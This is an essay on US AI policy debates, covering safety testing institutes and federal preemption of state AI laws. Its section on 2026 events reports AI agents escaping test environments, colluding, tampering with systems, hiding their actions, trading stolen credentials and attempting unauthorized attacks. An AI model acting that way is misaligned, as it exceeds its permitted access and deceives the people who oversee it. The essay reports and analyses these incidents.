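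The collider is an awkward precedent for Omaar's side, because its builders did roughly what Russell wanted AI developers to do. This does not show that AI is dangerous, since lacking a proof of safety is different from having evidence of harm. Omaar was also right that people have often wrongly predicted disaster from new technology.

### Searching for AGI

Omaar's most important concession was that policymakers "are unable to know which group is right about the future". Russell started from much the same uncertainty and concluded that it was far better to prepare too early than too late. That follows if preparing has few drawbacks, but Ng and Thierer thought that rules on developers would bring significant ones. Omaar proposed learning more first.

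She doubted that a scientific panel like the one on climate change would work, because research on AI safety was too young to support a solid consensus. She suggested a body modelled on the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. Her Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute would agree on a definition of AGI, perhaps with several levels, and design tests for it. It would also plan whom to notify, and how, if anyone built AGI. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to the institute.

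Governments instead created bodies that look for danger without waiting for AGI to arrive. The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and CAISI is its American counterpart. The UK institute grew out of a taskforce led by Hogarth, whose phrase Omaar disliked, and says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Not waiting for AGI is the better design because, as Bengio said at the forum, an AI that could design a lethal, contagious virus would be very dangerous even if it were bad at everything else. A search for general intelligence could miss such an AI. Omaar's plan for what happens after a detection is still useful, because a testing body that finds something alarming also needs to know whom to alert.

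ITIF came to support this kind of testing. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Castro and Omaar endorsed the bill for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation in *Letter in Support of the Future of AI Innovation Act*. They praised its provisions for permanent staff and model evaluation facilities, and its plan to share data on AI incidents with allies. Congress did not pass the bill.

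ITIF's first reactions had been very different. When Russell, Bengio and others called for a six-month pause in March 2023, Castro replied in *The Sky Is Not Falling* that "Skynet is not on the horizon", a reference to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. In June David Moschella, a non-resident fellow, wrote in ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) that machines turning against humans "remains the stuff of science fiction". He expected general intelligence beyond the human level to take "a very long time, if ever". He also thought AI's risks would build up gradually, like those of climate change, leaving governments time to respond. Omaar's position has held up better because she made no such forecast.

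### Thierer's science-fiction charge

Thierer's view was much closer to Moschella's. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024), he complained that too much of the debate concerned "hypothetical, worst-case scenarios pulled straight from the dystopian plots of science fiction stories". He said these stories lead to calls for regulating AI before it has caused harm. He wanted lawmakers to judge a system's outputs, or how it performs in the real world, and to leave alone the inputs and processes used to build it.

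Adam Thierer does take some of the dangers seriously. In his 2023 R Street Institute study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he accepts that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses of AI. But he rejects a global AI regulator, and he considers pauses futile because no major power will stop developing AI while its adversaries continue. That is a serious objection to Bourgon's coalition, which would need China's cooperation or a very effective embargo on chips.

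The science-fiction charge is weaker, because a novelist's having imagined something is not evidence about whether it will happen. Russell had anticipated the charge in his statement, saying that films get the danger wrong by imagining machines that become conscious. "Competence is the problem", he wrote, as it is for a person who loses to a chess program.

Regulating outputs works well when the harm is visible and limited, and it avoids some crude rules. Ng compared regulating models by the computing power used to train them to regulating electric motors by horsepower, when a small motor can also run a bioweapons lab. Bengio defended computing power as a temporary proxy, because nobody knows what an advanced system can do before building it. But Thierer's distinction between outputs and computation has no obvious place for a test of what a finished model can do. Such a test in one sense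 looks at outputs, because it examines the model's behavior, but it happens before anyone gets hurt. A rule based on test results could satisfy his objection to regulating computation and still delay a release, which he would presumably oppose.

Nobody pressed Thierer on this at the hearings where the opposing witness is known. Turner Lee, the critic at the March 2024 hearing, studies digital inclusion. In April 2025 he testified alongside Stoyanovich, who works on responsible uses of data, and Allen, a national security specialist. The critic in May 2025 was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and in June it was the security expert Bruce Schneier, who was worried about federal data. Congress mostly heard the two sides separately. The safety experts had their own hearing in July 2023, for which *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists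 Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as witnesses. That September, Thierer did share a panel with Dan Hendrycks, who had organized a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but it was at a Brookings webinar, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), rather than before Congress.

### What models did in 2026

Some of the 2023 hypotheticals can now be tested. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and sets models to attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a small, weakly defended one. By December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to break into the same network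 in any of its runs.

The test was limited because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than they should have had. The result is still strong evidence about misuse, since a thief who stole a model would try to remove the safeguards too. Ng argued in 2023 that if AI makes security flaws easier to find, the advantage goes to the defender, who can fix them. A test without defenders can't show whether he was right. He made an exception for an attacker with advanced AI targeting a regional bank without it, and the result makes that case look more worrying, though it isn't evidence about pathogens.

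OpenAI's incidents concern accidents. In August the company reported that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into its network during internal tests. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that some escaped restricted test environments, worked together, tampered with company systems and tried to hide what they had done. In July agents had also breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Scientific American, the agents turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they traded stolen credentials and assignments for weeks. OpenAI deleted the board and revoked the credentials, but the agents rebuilt the board another way.

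This is now hard to dismiss as science fiction. Breaking into other computers was one of Russell's red lines, and Bengio had warned that AI systems might deceive people and form coalitions. The agents' cooperation also suggests that Ng's estimate of a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems would fail to stop a rogue one was too low, although these agents all belonged to one company and none was guarding against the rest.

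The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes and tasks so difficult that the agents cheated. On that account, the agents were trying to finish their work, and nothing suggests that they wanted power or survival for its own sake. This is a mild form of the behavior Bengio worries about, in which a system trained with rewards learns to succeed by means its developers never intended. Bourgon and Omaar disagreed about whether that behavior would become catastrophic in a more capable system, and the question remains open. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Scientific American that people were lumping together different kinds of failure. At Meta, for instance, a testing error gave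 a model internet access before it attacked another company.

Greater capability hasn't solved the problem so far. In September, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

The incidents also raise the question of how governments would find out about them. Omaar's institute would have depended on companies volunteering information. Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had traced the OpenAI agents to more places than previously known. One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which the agents edited nearly 30 times and used to pass each other helpful links.

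Thierer's outputs standard is also hard to apply to these cases. The break-ins were outcomes, so his approach would let the government act on them, but they happened during internal tests, before there was a product for a regulator to recall. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, so it fits poorly when an agent breaks in and nobody told it to. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence, but only after finding out about the break-in.

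## The case for overriding state AI laws

Even if Congress rejected every licensing bill, fifty state legislatures could still impose new rules on AI companies. Thierer therefore asked Congress for federal preemption, which means that federal law would override state law. He presented three versions of this request between June 2024 and September 2025, and the later versions asked for less.

### From a moratorium to a shortlist

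The June 2024 version would have restricted the federal government as well as the states. Thierer (2024) proposed to the Joint Economic Committee a "learning period moratorium", in which Congress would temporarily bar new AI-specific regulation while existing law continued to apply. The moratorium would block any new general-purpose AI agency, licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability", and would override state and local rules that interfered with a national market. During the pause, policymakers would find out which problems needed regulation, and every federal department would review how its existing powers applied to AI. Thierer did not say how long the pause should last. He accepted exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement, which states traditionally control, but admitted that it would be hard to separate these areas from the rest because AI affects almost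 every field.

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation to the budget bill. It applied only to the states, leaving Congress and federal agencies free to regulate. Thierer defended the moratorium a week later at the hearing recorded in the committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). He asked members to picture an entrepreneur facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions" and compliance requirements. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, said his own digital-asset company had struggled to operate across states against a larger rival with more lawyers. He wanted a single federal framework, but warned that having no guardrails could cause real harm.

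Representative Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, told the hearing that "no one wants this to be 10 years" and that he would prefer months. He saw the ten-year term as a way to get everyone to negotiate. He said states had blocked a national privacy law because they had grown attached to their own laws, and he wanted to prevent the same thing with AI. Representative Lori Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad but thought a moratorium would give Congress another reason not to act. Her argument is stronger, because companies that face fifty sets of rules have a strong motive to accept a federal law, and a ten-year moratorium would remove that motive.

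By September the Senate had rejected the moratorium. Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could try again or could override particular kinds of state law instead. His first priority for override was state rules on frontier models and the companies that build them. He argued that such rules affect people far outside the state that passes them, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to write them well. His second was state laws that require bias audits or impact assessments of AI systems. He argued that any such requirements should be federal, though states could still punish discrimination after it happened.

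For whatever remained, NIST and CAISI would run a working group with the states to agree on definitions, such as what counts as "high risk" AI. CAISI would also oversee the safety and security of frontier models, with more authority and money if Congress chose to provide them.

Thierer conceded more than he had before. He said Congress could consider "light-touch" federal safety rules, including transparency requirements and tailored liability rules, and that states could keep control of how their police, schools and election officials use AI. When Representative Ted Lieu asked what Congress should regulate, Thierer said it could build on ideas already circulating in California and New York. These positions don't strictly contradict his 2024 plan, which opposed only "open-ended" liability and allowed for transparency measures. But in 2024 he mostly wanted to restrain regulators, and he was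 now describing a federal safety office with substantive duties.

That office might not be able to do the job. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who shared Thierer's dislike of European rules, said at the same hearing that the Trump administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated" NIST. If she was right, overriding state rules on frontier models would leave very little in their place.

### The two precedents

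Thierer's May statement relied on two earlier moratoriums. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from taxing internet access and from singling out online commerce for extra taxes. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 limited safety regulation of private human spaceflight.

| Measure | Whom it restrained | What it blocked | Original length |
|---|---|---|---|
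| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | States and localities | Taxes on internet access, and multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce | 3 years |
| Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act (2004) | Federal Aviation Administration | Most rules to protect the people on board | 8 years |
| House AI moratorium (2025) | States and localities | Most laws aimed specifically at AI | 10 years |

The 1998 tax law still let states collect their ordinary sales tax on online purchases, much as the House plan would have let them apply their ordinary consumer laws to AI. But the 1998 act covered only taxes. States could still pass internet laws on privacy, fraud and security, and states that already taxed internet access could continue. The House moratorium would have covered almost every subject and suspended AI laws already in force.

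According to the R Street Institute, Thierer told the House Science subcommittee in April 2025 that the 1990s framework included a ten-year tax moratorium. The moratorium was originally set for three years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. That history doesn't support Obernolte's hope that an AI moratorium would end early.

The spaceflight law is a poor match for the House plan because it restrained a federal agency, not the states. It is closer to Thierer's 2024 version, but he left out two of its features. The Federal Aviation Administration could step in early if a design killed or seriously injured someone, or nearly did. Companies also still needed a federal licence to launch, because a rocket can hurt people on the ground who never agreed to the risk. Congress let informed passengers accept the risk only because it already had a licensing system to protect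 everyone else. An AI moratorium that allowed similar early intervention would have been much easier to defend.

In September, Representative Jamie Raskin asked whether Congress had ever overridden state laws without replacing them. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, couldn't think of a case. The law barring state internet taxes is one, since no federal internet tax replaced them. But overriding a tax is easier to justify than overriding a safety rule, because the state loses revenue in the first case and may leave someone unprotected in the second.

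In oral testimony recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Thierer also compared AI to drugs and aviation. He said, correctly, that nobody would want "50 FDAs", or fifty aviation regulators that made planes change at every state line. But Congress limited the states' role in those fields because a federal agency was setting the standards, and Congress requires federal approval for new drugs and aircraft designs. Thierer wanted the same uniformity for AI without that kind of agency.

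### A thousand bills

As evidence of urgency, Thierer warned in May that state and other lawmakers had introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. The R Street Institute traces the figure to the House committee's memo for the hearing. By November the total had passed 1,100, according to the institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025).

Most of these bills would not have regulated how companies build AI. Kak testified at the May hearing that about half of the states' proposals concerned deepfakes, and that others dealt with scams or required companies to disclose their use of AI. In *The State of State AI* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, tracked only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. It found about 210, of which about 20 became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures, using a broader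 definition, counted around 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025. On either count, the headline figure greatly overstates the number of new rules a developer had to follow.

Colorado gave Thierer a good example of how one law can still matter more than a thousand failed bills. In 2024 the state passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Governor Jared Polis signed it while warning about its "complex compliance regime". He later asked Congress to override it and endorsed the moratorium. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law. Kak defended it as common sense, since it mainly required disclosures and impact assessments. Nobody at the hearing knew what the law would cost. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, who supported the moratorium, said it was too early for good estimates and cited a European figure of €330,000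 for complying with one element of the EU's AI Act.

Thierer made two complaints about state AI laws that are hard to reconcile. He said companies would face a confusing patchwork, and also that California or New York would set the rules for everyone because firms would follow the strictest standard nationwide. If firms did that, they would have one main standard to meet. The second complaint would then be that Texans have no vote in California, which is a serious point about democracy but has little to do with the number of state bills.

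Both complaints are strongest for frontier models. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told the September hearing that a pig farmer can build new pens to satisfy California, but that training a second frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking. Lieu asked Richards how a company could release one model if several states each demanded different tests. Richards admitted it would be "very challenging". He said he opposed only broad preemption and would welcome a reasonable federal AI law.

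So far the largest states have moved closer together. Frazier called California's SB 53, then awaiting the governor's signature, "the least bad" state bill on AI development and praised its disclosure rules and whistleblower protections. The bill became law eleven days after the hearing. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, whom Thierer had quoted on the dangers of a patchwork, signed a frontier-model law after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's. These two similar transparency laws are far from fifty conflicting licensing systems, though other states could still diverge.

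### Which laws would survive

Richards called broad preemption "reckless" in the legal sense, meaning that it disregards an obvious risk. He said that if Congress had stopped states from regulating the internet in 2000, Americans would have no broad requirement for website privacy policies, no laws making companies report data breaches, no laws on facial recognition, and no ban on employers demanding workers' social media passwords. He argued that these protections helped Silicon Valley by building trust, and that without them people would still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card numbers.

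The Amazon example doesn't work because Amazon was taking card payments in 1995, eight years before the first state breach-notification law took effect, and federal law already limited cardholders' losses from fraud. Richards's list is more persuasive as a record of what states did while Congress did nothing. Few if any members of either party now want companies to be free to hide data breaches.

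Obernolte thought critics had misread the moratorium, and told them to "read the freaking bill". It would have let states enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including their laws on fraud and deceptive business practices. In September, Thierer said that civil rights, consumer protection and competition law would also still apply, and that "we should throw the book at bad actors". So the moratorium would not have made AI companies immune from state law, as critics charged. But some general laws fit AI badly. Representative Deborah Ross mentioned Nevada's ban on using AI to provide mental health care. Without such a ban, a state could try to apply its ordinary licensing rules for therapists to a chatbot, but a court might decide that they cover only people.

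Kak objected that general laws mostly work through lawsuits, which are slow and expensive and begin after someone has been hurt. She described the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She argued that "prevention is the cure" because no court order can bring him back.

Representative Hank Johnson doubted that even the lawsuits would survive a federal override. Setzer's mother was suing Character.AI partly under common law, the law that judges develop case by case, which includes negligence. Johnson cited *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which a patient sued the maker of a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices. The Supreme Court held that the word covers common-law duties too, so the patient lost. Thierer's September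 statement cites the same medical device provision as an example of Congress protecting a national market. However, the FDA had reviewed the catheter before doctors used it, while no federal agency had to review a chatbot.

Whether a federal law overriding state AI laws would also block common-law suits depends on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a fatal boating accident because a federal ban on any state "law or regulation" on boat equipment did not cover common-law claims. The House moratorium used the same phrase, so Johnson was probably too sure that it would have ended suits like the Setzer case. Frazier told the hearing that common law survives unless Congress very clearly says otherwise, and the chairman, Darrell Issa, wanted any bill to protect it. One explicit sentence on common-law claims would settle most of the matter.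 It would not fully remove Richards's further worry that companies would raise preemption as a defense in case after case, and that injured people would have to pay lawyers to argue about it.

### What Congress did

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors and, by Lieu's count, 20 Republican attorneys general and 130 Republican state lawmakers. A last-minute compromise between Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted more state laws, including some that protect children online. Thierer thought it offered "a path forward", but Blackburn withdrew her support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the White House's AI Action Plan, published later that month, endorsed a more limited version of preemption.

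House Republicans tried again in November to override state AI laws. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, wrote for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that they were considering using the annual defense bill to do so. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" the next day. Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that the text was still not public several days later, and thought the division of power between Washington and the states was too complex to settle all at once.

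That month, *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (Castro, 2025), from ITIF, answered fifteen common questions. Castro based his case on the rule that a general-purpose technology should not have "50 different state rulebooks", and added that preemption is neither new nor unusual. Congress does often override state law, but the rule is too simple. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and state commissions have set household electricity prices for about a century. Thierer and Chilson had argued in 2023 that AI's many uses make a single federal regulator unsuitable. That variety is also a reason to let states handle some uses, as Thierer's own exceptions for schools and policing imply.

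Republicans were too divided to pass preemption of state AI laws. Reason (2025) reported that Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy saw the plan as federal overreach, and that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Opposition from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley made a separate bill unlikely to get the 60 Senate votes it needed. The defense bill became law without preemption.

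Trump turned to an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Thierer had suggested in September that the department might investigate state AI laws that burden interstate commerce. According to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, the order also called for a proposal that Congress override state and local laws with a uniform federal framework. The White House published its framework in March 2026, and Castro praised it, but Congress had not enacted it by early December.

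By December 2026, momentum in Congress had shifted toward regulating frontier models. Hashim and colleagues compared three major proposals that month: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator without overriding stronger state laws. California and New York could therefore keep their stricter rules for frontier models, which were the rules Thierer had most wanted Congress to remove.
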